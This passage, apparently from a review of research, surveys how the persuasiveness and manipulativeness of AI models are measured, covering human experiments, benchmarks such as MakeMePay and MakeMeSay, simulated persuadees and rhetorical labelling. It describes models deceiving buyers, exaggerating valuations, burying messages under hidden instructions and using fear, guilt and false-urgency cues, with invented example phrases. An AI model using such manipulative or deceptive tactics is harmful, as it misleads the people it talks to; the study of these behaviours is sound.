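Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used this design to compare AI models with skilled human persuaders. They collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees in four experiments, and published their plans for each before gathering data. In the first three, a person or an AI model argued for one of ten British policies. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, and the researchers told them to persuade by providing information. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the persuadees whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

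Every group of human persuaders except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten policies that every group argued for.

| Persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
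| Selected laypeople | 87 | Best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | About 10,000 career conversations each; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | The same debaters after about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's margin of 4.6 points over the elite debaters (95 per cent confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1) is based on AI conversations from all three experiments. It rises to 6.0 points if only those from the debaters' own experiment are used. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders matched the AI average of 13.9 points. The best of them, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9. Among persuadees who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it,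 compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for the source of the lead. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. So in one condition the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a confidence interval of −1.7 to 1.6. Conversations with the slower AI had as many turns as those with the fast one, so shorter conversations don't explain the drop.

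### Why labels could not have found the cause

An auditor with only the transcripts would have noticed that the AI's messages were much longer and contained more of almost everything else, since a 294-word message has room for more statistics, reassurance and appeals to authority than a 54-word one. Any of these might have explained the AI's lead. Finding out which mattered required deliberately changing one feature and seeing whether the effect changed. Reply time may also have contributed, and a transcript without time stamps doesn't show whether a reply took one second or ninety.

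The coaching shows how someone reading transcripts could misjudge persuasiveness. The debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, and could see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their transcripts would have shown them becoming more like the AI, yet their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, too little to distinguish from chance.

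Plausible explanations based on style also failed. In an earlier study, Schoenegger and colleagues had traced part of a model's advantage over people to "maximisers", words such as "completely". In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, the AI used fewer of these words than the human persuaders did and was still more persuasive. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or attentive listening did no better than those who had relied on facts.

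Restricting the AI changed the length, speed and information content of its messages all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the amount of information as the explanation, but this comparison did not vary it separately. Holding the speed constant while changing the length would have been more informative.

Listeners are also poor judges of what persuaded them. Persuadees' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. An auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot deceived people therefore has to check its claims rather than rely on a questionnaire.

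### Donations and later opinions

People can change a survey answer without giving up any money, so the fourth experiment measured real donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI about a neutral topic, and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded slightly more people to give something, but most of its advantage came from larger donations.

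The persuadees also rated how much their partner had used each of seven ways of encouraging donations, from stirring emotions to explaining what a gift would achieve. They rated the AI higher on all seven. Because the AI was told to focus on what donations achieve, the researchers suspect that some of the ratings reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted all the participants again. Among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. When people received a new £1 bonus, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on donations. An audit that measured attitudes only at the end of the conversation would therefore greatly overstate the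 lasting change.

Several writers doubt that such results carry over to ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that they don't, because every political campaign and intelligence agency can use this technology, yet there is no sign of it working in practice. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks they probably don't, and adds that AI's persuasive abilities are much less well understood than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says turning persuasive ability into real influence may be difficult.

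These doubts are reasonable, but they concern both the effect of one conversation, which an experiment measures, and influence on an election, which also depends on how many people have such conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues paid the people being persuaded to give their attention for a quarter of an hour, which few campaigns can do. They also tested only strangers communicating by text, and they disabled copying and pasting, which may have slowed the human persuaders. A campaign could learn more by randomly assigning real voters to talk to a chatbot or not, whereas labelling the chatbot's messages would not show whether they influenced voters.

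### MakeMePay, MakeMeSay and other tests without people

Experiments on people take months and are expensive, and researchers can't ethically let a model swindle volunteers out of their savings. Developers also want results for every new model. Automated benchmarks replace the human listener with a second model or ask an LLM judge to score the text.

In MakeMePay, OpenAI's con-artist test, the second model plays the "mark", who has $100 and can donate by writing a tag with an amount in it. The result depends heavily on the mark's instructions. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests maintained by the UK government, has a version called *Make Me Pay* in which the default mark is cautious but not overly suspicious. A "guarded" mark is warned that the other person will try to deceive them and told never to give money away. A "generous" mark wants to give the money away as soon as possible, so persuading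 that mark takes very little skill.

In MakeMeSay, also from OpenAI, the manipulator has a secret codeword and must get the other player to say it without realising. If the word were "umbrella", the manipulator might ask about a rainy holiday. The manipulator wins if the other player says the word before the manipulator does and then can't identify it when asked to guess. According to Inspect Evals' *MakeMeSay*, OpenAI reported win rates of 30 per cent for GPT-4o and 40 per cent for o1, both now old models.

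A short trial in the same collection shows why a win rate should be reported with the reasons for the losses. GPT-4o won 35 per cent of its 20 rounds. In 30 per cent, the other player never said the codeword, and in 15 per cent they noticed the manipulation. In the remaining 20 per cent, GPT-4o broke the rules by saying the codeword first. All three kinds of failure lower the score equally, but saying the codeword first suggests that the model is bad at the game rather than at influencing people.

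### Nine methods and fifteen models

If these benchmarks all measured one ability, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Dementaviciute and colleagues checked this in October 2026 with the nine methods they had adapted, using the same persuadee (GPT-4.1 mini) and the same judge (GPT-4o) wherever a method needed one. The table also shows how closely each method's ranking followed general capability, which they measured with one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of instruction following.

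| Method | What the model has to do | What determines the score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Argue for a social or political claim | Change in the persuadee's stated support | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one argument over another | A judge's comparison with a GPT-4 text | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Encourage a simulated person to eat less meat | Change in stated intentions | 0.63 |
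| Rewrite Text | Make a human text more persuasive | A small model trained on human judgements | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Win a harmless request from a reluctant persuadee | A judge's rating of the attempt | 0.50 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the persuadee to say a codeword | Share of rounds won | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Con the persuadee out of money | Average donation | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | Whether the persuadee gives that answer | −0.57 |
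| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a group | Whether the other models adopt it | Not calculated |

The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to compare two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If one test ranks four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and another ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, each model's ranks differ by one, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6.

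The mean correlation between the methods was only 0.25, and no pair exceeded 0.73. Seven different models came first on at least one method. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two methods and last on another. Mislead Debate gave unstable results, so the researchers left it out of the mean. The other eight methods ranked the models consistently when the researchers split each method's items in half and compared the halves, so random noise can't explain much of the disagreement. Most of the agreement came from small models, which usually finished near the bottom. Among the five most powerful models, which concern regulators most, the mean correlation was zero.

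Refusals explain part of this. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of MakeMeSay and nearly every conversation in MakeMePay, and each refusal scored zero. When the researchers excluded refusals and empty replies, the mean correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

That adjustment misses models that refuse indirectly. In False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64 per cent of its paragraphs it corrected the false statement it was supposed to defend. This lowered its score, because those paragraphs didn't persuade readers of the falsehood. When GPT-5.6 Sol did argue for the falsehood, it succeeded 91 per cent of the time, compared with a median of 63 per cent for all the models. When the researchers counted only paragraphs that argued for the falsehood, False Claim's average agreement with the other methods rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

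The kind of task also seems to matter. The five methods that used rational persuasion tasks had a mean correlation of 0.56 with one another. The three reliable manipulation methods were almost uncorrelated with each other (0.03) and with the rest (0.06). Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five rational tasks and in the bottom two on all three manipulative ones.

Eight methods are too few to make this pattern certain. The researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping them, and none remained statistically significant after correction for the number of attempts. The classification of Benign Request is also debatable. It counts as rational persuasion because its goal is harmless, but its prompt offers the model fifteen manipulative strategies. Classifying it differently reduces the gap between agreement within groups and agreement across them from 0.40 to between 0.19 and 0.39.

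### Manipulation in six settings

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, looked for a similar consistency in how readily models manipulate. They ran 13,590 scenarios with six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a bargaining game, a model could exaggerate how much it valued some tokens to get more of them. In a sales task, it answered a buyer's factual questions about a product that might have known defects. The other settings were a debate, a village with a common fund, a hiring-style committee with a secretly biased member, and an inbox in which the model had a hidden instruction to bury certain messages.

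The researchers ranked the models in each setting by how much they manipulated when the instructions allowed it. The mean rank correlation was 0.055 across the ten possible pairs of the first five settings. (They added the sixth, the inbox, later to test predictions from the other five.) The rankings for the debate and the sales task were negatively correlated, at −0.54.

A correlation based on six models is very imprecise. If two rankings are unrelated, its standard error is about 0.45, compared with 0.27 for Dementaviciute and colleagues' fifteen models, so a value of −0.54 could easily arise by chance. The mean of ten pairs is steadier, but the pairs share the same six models. The study gives good reason to doubt that a model has one general tendency to manipulate, though it can't rule out a modest one.

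Its findings about the settings are more useful for designing tests. In the sales task, false and misleading answers depended mainly on the quality of the product, since a good product has few flaws to conceal. In the village game, they depended more on whether the instructions permitted manipulation. An auditor who tested a sales chatbot only on good products would probably conclude that it was honest, even after trying many different instructions.

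### Do simulated persuadees react like people?

Most automated tests assume that a simulated persuadee responds to a message roughly as a person would. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this assumption with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes their mind. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies in which one had changed the poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models played the poster and decided whether each reply had changed their view. The models agreed only slightly with the real posters, with kappas from 0.08 to 0.18. Predicting a stranger's change of mind is difficult, so a person might have done poorly too. But the models agreed with one another much more than with the posters, which suggests a shared bias.

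The posters and the models also responded differently to Aristotle's appeals. Replies that used pathos alone persuaded 42 per cent of the posters but 24 per cent of the models, on average. Replies that combined ethos and pathos persuaded 43 per cent of the posters and 49 per cent of the models. Chen and colleagues conclude that models give too little weight to emotion and too much to credibility. If so, a benchmark with simulated persuadees would underrate a chatbot that tells moving stories and overrate one that repeatedly mentions Dr Marsh.

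The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. Only about 1 per cent of the replies, roughly 60, used pathos alone. The few replies that used ethos alone persuaded people and models at about the same rate, so the case for ethos rests on replies that combined it with other appeals. The models' reactions also depended on their role. All eight were harder to persuade when the researchers asked them to observe the poster instead of playing the poster.

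*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) matched each of 391 people in Britain with a simulated version of themselves. Both read the same comments on topics such as basic income and weight-loss drugs. When the models were given a person's original opinion, five of the six did not consistently err in one direction when predicting the final one. Without it, their predictions failed, and adding the person's age, sex and personality did not help. The simulated people also changed their opinions more often than the real ones, but by less, and the models couldn't identify which comments people would find most convincing. That last failure matters most for a persuasion benchmark, which is meant to distinguish more persuasive messages from less persuasive ones.

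Simulated customers are also less likely than real ones to resist a sale. Liang Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in each conversation, a model wrote the customer's next message from the conversation so far. It imitated eventual buyers well, but eventual non-buyers showed resistance in 25 per cent of their real messages and only 13.5 per cent of their simulated ones. After a sales pitch, 75 per cent of simulated customers weighed up the offer, compared with 45 per cent of real ones, so pushy selling would look more effective in simulation than it is. Telling the model that it could lose interest mostly shifted the errors onto the customers who did buy.

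*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) explains how even random assignment can fail in a simulation. Suppose one group of simulated customers sees a supplement for £5 and another sees it for £80. The model may simulate richer customers in the second group, because expensive supplements usually have richer buyers. The groups then differ in more than the price, so comparing them no longer isolates the price's effect. Asking about something the price could not have changed, such as the customer's income before the offer, can reveal this problem. Describing each customer in more detail at the start reduces it.

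### The reply to the disagreement

Some researchers prefer not to measure effects when the topic is dangerous. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that experiments on people are expensive and ethically difficult, and that simulated listeners are unreliable. It therefore measures how often a model tries to persuade, which an auditor can see in the model's messages.

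Those who favor measuring effects accept that attempts are also worth counting. Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting direct and indirect refusals separately from success, because willingness and ability differ. They also recommend using several tasks that match the risk in question, stating what each asked the model to do, and reporting how closely the scores follow general capability. These recommendations specify tests better and explain much of the disagreement without suggesting that effects were the wrong thing to measure. Two tests can rank models differently and both be accurate if they measure different abilities.

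Disagreement between benchmarks is not a reason to prefer reading transcripts, because methods of reading transcripts disagree too. The supplement reply contained one clear fallacy according to one list and four techniques according to another. Zaman and colleagues' near-zero correlation also comes mostly from scores of behaviour. Except in the debate, they scored what the models said or did, such as giving a buyer misleading answers, and not whether anyone was deceived. Someone who counted manipulative moves in only one of those settings would have been just as wrong about the others.

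The weaknesses of simulated persuadees are harder to address. The obvious remedy is to compare each simulation with people before relying on it, and some of the scoring methods have done well in such comparisons. On the Rationale task, the judge agreed with human verdicts 77 per cent of the time. An auditor of the supplement chatbot could make a similar comparison by giving volunteers a small budget and recording whether they buy, as long as nobody receives a harmful product. No ethical version of that experiment exists for a scam that takes people's savings, so the auditor cannot check the simulated result against a human one.

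## Do rhetorical labels predict changes of mind?

If auditors could predict from a chatbot's replies how many people it would persuade, they would not need to test it on volunteers or on simulated customers, which buy too easily. Supporters of labelling have some reason to hope for this, because teachers of rhetoric have held since Aristotle that certain appeals move an audience. If so, a reply full of these appeals should change more minds than a plain one. Supporters of measuring effects expect the labels to predict persuasion only weakly at best, because an appeal that persuades one listener may irritate another.

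Rhetorical labels can record process harm even if they don't predict changes of mind. But a developer assumes they do predict such changes if it trains a model to make fewer emotional appeals and then claims the model has become less persuasive. A regulator makes the same assumption if it ranks chatbots by their cue counts and calls the ranking a measure of impact.

### Eight ways of telling a model to persuade

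Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest relevant test, described in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. It took place before the contest between AI and elite debaters. They report 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. The participant total counts some people more than once, and the recruitment site's account numbers suggest there were 42,357 people, all UK adults. The models included GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025, but newer models are now well ahead.

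As in the later contest, participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after talking to a model, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. For each conversation, the model received one of eight instructions at random.

| Prompt | What it told the model to do |
|---|---|
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible, with no particular strategy |
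| Information | Present a lot of high-quality facts and evidence |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative |
| Moral reframing | Tie the position to the listener's core moral values |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the listener's own views at length before arguing |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones |
| Debate | Combine rhetorical elements found in debates in the UK Parliament |
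| Mega | Choose any, all or none of the other strategies |

With the basic prompt, the models moved opinion by 8.34 points relative to the control group. With the information prompt, they moved it by 10.60 points, or 27 per cent more. The researchers estimated the difference between the two prompts at 2.29 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75), rather than the 2.26 given by subtraction, because they averaged the comparisons separately. The next-best prompt moved opinion 1.37 points more than the basic one.

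Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic prompt. Both techniques come from research on how people persuade each other. An auditor who had read that research might have flagged a model that appealed to listeners' deepest values as especially persuasive, but in this study such a model would on average have been less persuasive than one given no advice.

The choice of strategy also mattered less than some differences between models. Two versions of GPT-4o, the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.50 points, more than the gain from the information prompt. Two chatbots with the same mix of labelled strategies could therefore still differ substantially in how persuasive they are.

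### Claims per conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the information prompt worked because it made the models state more facts. They used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. They then averaged the claim counts and final opinions for each prompt in each of four sets of conversations, which gave 32 pairs of averages.

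Prompts that produced more claims also tended to persuade better, with a correlation of 0.77. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the true correlation could be anywhere from very weak to almost perfect. The slope estimate is more precise, at 0.30 points of opinion change for each additional claim (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The pattern also appeared when the researchers replaced the number of claims with participants' ratings of how informative the conversation was.

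These are averages across many conversations, and an auditor may have only a few. A prompt that yields 20 claims on average will produce 5 in some conversations and 40 in others, and the analysis doesn't show whether the conversations with more claims were more persuasive. The researchers had good reason to compare averages by prompt, because they assigned the prompts at random and listeners couldn't influence which one the model received. But averages can correlate strongly even when the number of claims is a poor predictor of persuasion in a single conversation.

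The number of claims can't be the whole explanation either. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model to predict which of at least twelve candidate replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that reply. This made the open models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points. That rate was estimated from prompts and may not apply to training, but if it is roughly right, most of the improvement came from something else, such as better-chosen facts or better wording. The researchers estimate that information density explains 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75 per cent among models with their developers' own training.

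### More claims, fewer of them accurate

A model that persuades people with factual claims seems to persuade them rationally if the claims are true. To check their accuracy, the researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. It rated 81 per cent of them above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

The information prompt lowered the share of accurate claims in the most persuasive models. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under the information prompt and 78 per cent under the other prompts. The model also made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 without it. That works out to roughly ten inaccurate claims per conversation with the prompt and about two without it. GPT-4.5's accuracy also fell under the information prompt, from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment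 and from 82 to 72 per cent in another.

There is mild evidence that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it persuaded people slightly less than it did with the ordinary information prompt, though the difference of 0.73 points could be chance. They also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. The Llama test was weak, though, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A model that made false claims much more often might have had a different effect.

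The accuracy figures are the same in the July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, as in the manuscript that Science accepted, and so are the main results for the prompts. The correlation was 0.76 in the preprint, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. The other changes mostly concern an estimate of what the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt could do. Its effect on people who began by disagreeing fell from 26.5 points to 26.1, and its share of inaccurate claims rose from 29.7 per cent to 30.0. (The accepted manuscript still describes the effect on opponents as 74.3 per cent above average, which fits the old figure better than the new one.)

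A change of wording between the preprint and the accepted version matters more for auditors. The preprint only contrasts information with the other techniques. The accepted version adds that storytelling, deep canvassing and the rest were weaker only as these models carried them out, and that they may suit human persuaders better than machines. For example, a chatbot has no personal experiences to draw on when it is told to share them.

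### DeepMind's eight cues

Hackenburg and colleagues studied mostly respectable strategies, whereas Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied eight cues that they consider manipulative by definition. Their nine experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in conversations about public policy, investments or health supplements. The researchers chose the cues from an earlier classification after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The examples in the table are invented.

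| Cue | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Makes someone feel they have acted badly or harmed others, or will do so by failing to act | "You owe it to your family" |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a real danger or invents one | "Another bad month could wreck your heart" |
| Othering and maligning | Sets up an in-group and an out-group, and blames or disparages the out-group | "Lazy doctors don't care if you sleep" |
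| Doubt in environment | Undermines trust in the information that other people or institutions provide | "The papers won't print the truth about sleep" |
| Doubt in perception | Undermines trust in the person's own judgement, abilities or memory | "You're too tired to judge this yourself" |
| False promise | Offers a reward that the speaker can't ensure and that is very unlikely | "You'll never have a bad night again" |
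| Social conformity pressure | Presses someone to follow the norms of another person, a group or society | "Everyone at your age takes something" |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pushes for a decision by stressing limited time or supply | "The offer ends tonight" |

In two of the three conditions, people talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to oppose a policy. Under explicit steering, the researchers told it to use manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, they didn't tell it to manipulate, and they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. People in the third condition read one-sided cards.

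An LLM judge found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies under explicit steering and in 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering. Fear, guilt and othering were the most common cues. These figures cover only the conversations about public policy, because the researchers had tested the judge only on that subject.

### Three times the cues, similar results

In the policy experiments, explicit steering was hardly more effective than non-explicit steering, although it should have been much more effective if manipulative cues were what changed people's minds. Among people who started out neutral or on the model's side, the researchers counted a belief as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to full agreement, for example from 60 to 80. Beliefs strengthened in 371 of 660 people under explicit steering (56 per cent) and 377 of 684 under non-explicit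 steering (55 per cent), compared with 47 per cent of those who read cards.

The other outcomes were similar. Compared with the card readers, people who began on the opposite side had 2.10 times the odds of switching under explicit steering and 1.83 times the odds without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Almost the same number of people in the two steering conditions were willing to give up some of their bonus for a campaign group (175 of 1,193 and 174 of 1,192).

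The cues may still have had a modest effect. A rough calculation from the counts for strengthened beliefs gives a 95 per cent interval from about 4 points in favour of non-explicit steering to about 6 points in favour of explicit steering. A modest effect could still matter for a product with millions of users, but the interval rules out one that grows in proportion to the number of cues.

The researchers compared the two kinds of steering on four outcomes in each of the three subjects, and three of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference. Explicit steering strengthened more beliefs about investments (49 against 42 per cent) and about supplements (59 against 50 per cent). It also persuaded more people to switch supplements (55 against 41 per cent).

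These exceptions are the study's best evidence that manipulation works, and the supplement results are large enough to worry about. But nobody measured the cues in those conversations. The two sets of instructions also differed in whether they forbade deception. Only the non-explicit version did, so invented benefits might explain the difference just as well as guilt or fear. In the health experiments, the model without explicit steering also strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did, so part of the gap may be due to an unusually dull chatbot. Participants rated the health chatbot as more repetitive and less knowledgeable than the ones that discussed policy or money.

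Akbulut and colleagues also looked for links between particular cues and outcomes. Conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the person agreeing with the model or acting as it suggested. Those that contained othering, or doubt about the person's sources of information, were more likely to end in a change of belief. The researchers didn't correct these results for the number of tests. Eight cues and four outcomes would make 32 tests, though the actual number was smaller because they left out rarer cues. Of 32 tests, one or two should look significant by chance. According to a footnote, the results changed from the original version after the team corrected an error in how it had filtered the data.

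An auditor cannot conclude from these correlations that guilt trips backfire or that attacking outsiders works. The reasons also apply to the next study.

### Logos, pathos and ethos after every message

Most experiments measure participants' opinions only before and after the conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, also measured them after each message from the persuader, GPT-5, using a system they call PersuasionTrace. GPT-5.1 then rated each message for logos, pathos and ethos on a scale of 0 (absent), 1 (somewhat present) and 2 (dominant).

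The researchers averaged the ratings for each conversation and fitted a regression, which has roughly this form:

change of belief = β₀ + β₁ × logos + β₂ × pathos + β₃ × ethos + β₄ × initial belief

Each coefficient estimates how belief change differs in conversations that score one standard deviation higher on one appeal and the same on the others. The coefficient for ethos is β₃.

In the main sample of 32 people, the coefficient for ethos was −0.097, or about 10 points on a 100-point scale (p = 0.048). The coefficients for logos and pathos were −0.091 (p = 0.112) and 0.008 (p = 0.877). Only ethos has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it is just below. The ethos and logos estimates are nearly the same size, and the sample is too small to distinguish them, so the results don't establish that ethos backfires while logos has no effect.

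Moore and colleagues repeated the analysis on 750 dialogues from DebateGPT, an earlier collection. Ethos again had a negative coefficient (−0.161, p = 0.031), and logos and pathos were again not significant. They used a different kind of regression, so the sizes of the coefficients aren't comparable. Because the conversations were separate, the agreement on direction is some evidence for a negative association. But neither p-value for ethos would be significant after a standard correction for testing three appeals, which would lower the threshold to about 0.017.

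Pathos was not linked to persuasion in the regression, but it was when the researchers grouped people by how their beliefs moved during the conversation. In one group, 44 people hardly moved. In the other, 40 people moved a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back, and they had tended to receive more pathos. The researchers call their work on rhetoric correlational and exploratory, which is fair.

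*Change My View?* (2026), a larger study of labelled text, used the strategies in online discussions to predict whether somebody would be persuaded. Conceding a point had the largest positive coefficient (0.86), followed by building empathy (0.39). Credibility and emotional appeals made no detectable difference. Surprisingly, logical reasoning and evidence had a small negative coefficient (−0.16, p = 0.029), although the instruction to use evidence had worked best in the experiment on 707 issues. Both findings could be right, since the settings and persuaders differ. Evidence could also help in every conversation and still appear harmful when the conversations are pooled.

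### Appeals and resistant listeners

Persuaders adapt to their listeners. They have no need to continue once someone agrees, but if the person keeps objecting, they may try statistics, then flattery, then an appeal to family duty. In that case, the people who are hardest to persuade hear the most appeals, so the appeals will correlate with failure even if they help.

Suppose a chatbot talks to 100 open-minded people and 100 stubborn ones about a supplement. Suppose also that an appeal to guilt raises anyone's chance of buying it by 10 percentage points. The chatbot uses guilt on 20 of the open-minded people and 80 of the stubborn ones.

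| Listeners | Bought after a guilt appeal | Bought without one |
|---|---|---|
| Open-minded | 12 of 20 (60%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Stubborn | 16 of 80 (20%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Everyone | 28 of 100 (28%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

The example is set up so that guilt helps in both groups, but an auditor who saw only the bottom row would conclude that it cuts sales by a third. Statisticians call this confounding, because the listener's stubbornness affects both whether guilt is used and whether the listener buys.

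Models probably do adapt in this way. GPT-4 changed its mix of appeals as the consultants in the Boston Consulting Group study kept challenging it. When Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play the participant instead of a person, the persuader's cue rate rose from 30.3 to 64.5 per cent under explicit steering and from 8.8 to 22.3 per cent under non-explicit steering. They attribute the rise to differences in how real and simulated people behave, but some of it may have come from more aggressive instructions to the persuader, which they could use because no real person would read the result.

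Moore and colleagues accounted for initial belief, which removes part of the problem, but two people who both start at 30 out of 100 may still differ greatly in how willing they are to change their minds. The researchers also recorded beliefs after every message, and these data could help further. If the use of ethos rises after a listener resists, the resistance probably caused the rise, whereas a drop in belief straight after an appeal to credibility would suggest that the appeal contributed to the drop. Averaging the ratings over the whole conversation loses this order of events.

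Confounding can also make an appeal look more effective than it is. The DeepMind study covered three policies in each country, and one of the American ones was whether to stop funding the public broadcasters NPR and PBS. A model has more reason to cast doubt on the news media when arguing against the broadcasters than when arguing about high-speed rail. If people were also easier to persuade about broadcasting, casting doubt would correlate with successful persuasion even if it had no effect.

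The comparison between explicit and non-explicit steering doesn't have this weakness, because each person's chatbot was randomly assigned its instructions. It is therefore much stronger evidence against a simple link between cues and persuasion than the correlations are. But the cues may have displaced something useful. A message with three sentences appealing to fear has less room for facts, so the fear might have added about as much persuasion as the missing facts would have. The published results can't rule that out.

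An appeal to guilt could be a useful sign that a model is failing to persuade even if guilt isn't the reason, just as a falling barometer is a useful sign of a storm it doesn't cause. But this works only while the model keeps using guilt on the same kind of listener. If a new version opened every conversation with a guilt trip, a rule learned from the old version could lead auditors to expect it to persuade fewer people when it might persuade more. Auditors mostly want predictions about new models, so they need to know how the appeals themselves affect listeners.

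### What an instruction changes

Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this kind of confounding by assigning prompts at random, but they tested the effect of instructions to the model, whereas labels describe what the model wrote. The two can differ, since a model told to tell stories can still quote statistics, and one told to give information can describe a suffering child.

An instruction also changes many things at once, as the limits on the AI did in the later contest with elite debaters. In deep canvassing, the model is told to draw out the other person's views before it argues, which leaves less of a nine-minute conversation for the argument. It may have done poorly because of the lost time rather than because listening is a weak way to persuade. The researchers also suggest that people may see AI as less empathetic, so the same questions would work better coming from a human canvasser.

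For the same reason, the failure of the moral reframing prompt shows only that telling these models to rely on moral appeals worked less well than letting them choose. It doesn't show that moral appeals themselves fail. An auditor who finds a moral appeal in a transcript can't tell whether the model used it because it was instructed to, because the listener had raised a moral objection, or because it suited the topic. Only the first case resembles the experiment.

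### Is information a kind of logos?

Supporters of the three appeals can claim partial success from the experiment on 707 issues. The information prompt, which asked for evidence, outperformed every other prompt. *Persuasion Index* (2026), a framework that measures fifteen features of persuasive text, classifies evidence and specific detail under logos, along with logic and argumentation. By that classification, the result favors logos over the other two appeals.

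The point has some force, and it also undermines a stronger claim that supporters of measuring effects sometimes make, that reading transcripts is useless for predicting those effects. Researchers measure information density by counting the claims in a transcript. If it helps predict how far a group's views will shift, then the text does carry information about effects.

But a count of claims measures something different from a logos label. An argument can be pure logos without containing any checkable facts, as when someone points out that two of your beliefs contradict each other. A checkable fact can also serve ethos or pathos. The reply about Somnavel contains at least three checkable claims: that Dr Marsh recommends it, that 87 per cent of users slept better, and that the offer ends tonight. The recommendation counts as ethos under some rules, and the deadline is partly pathos.

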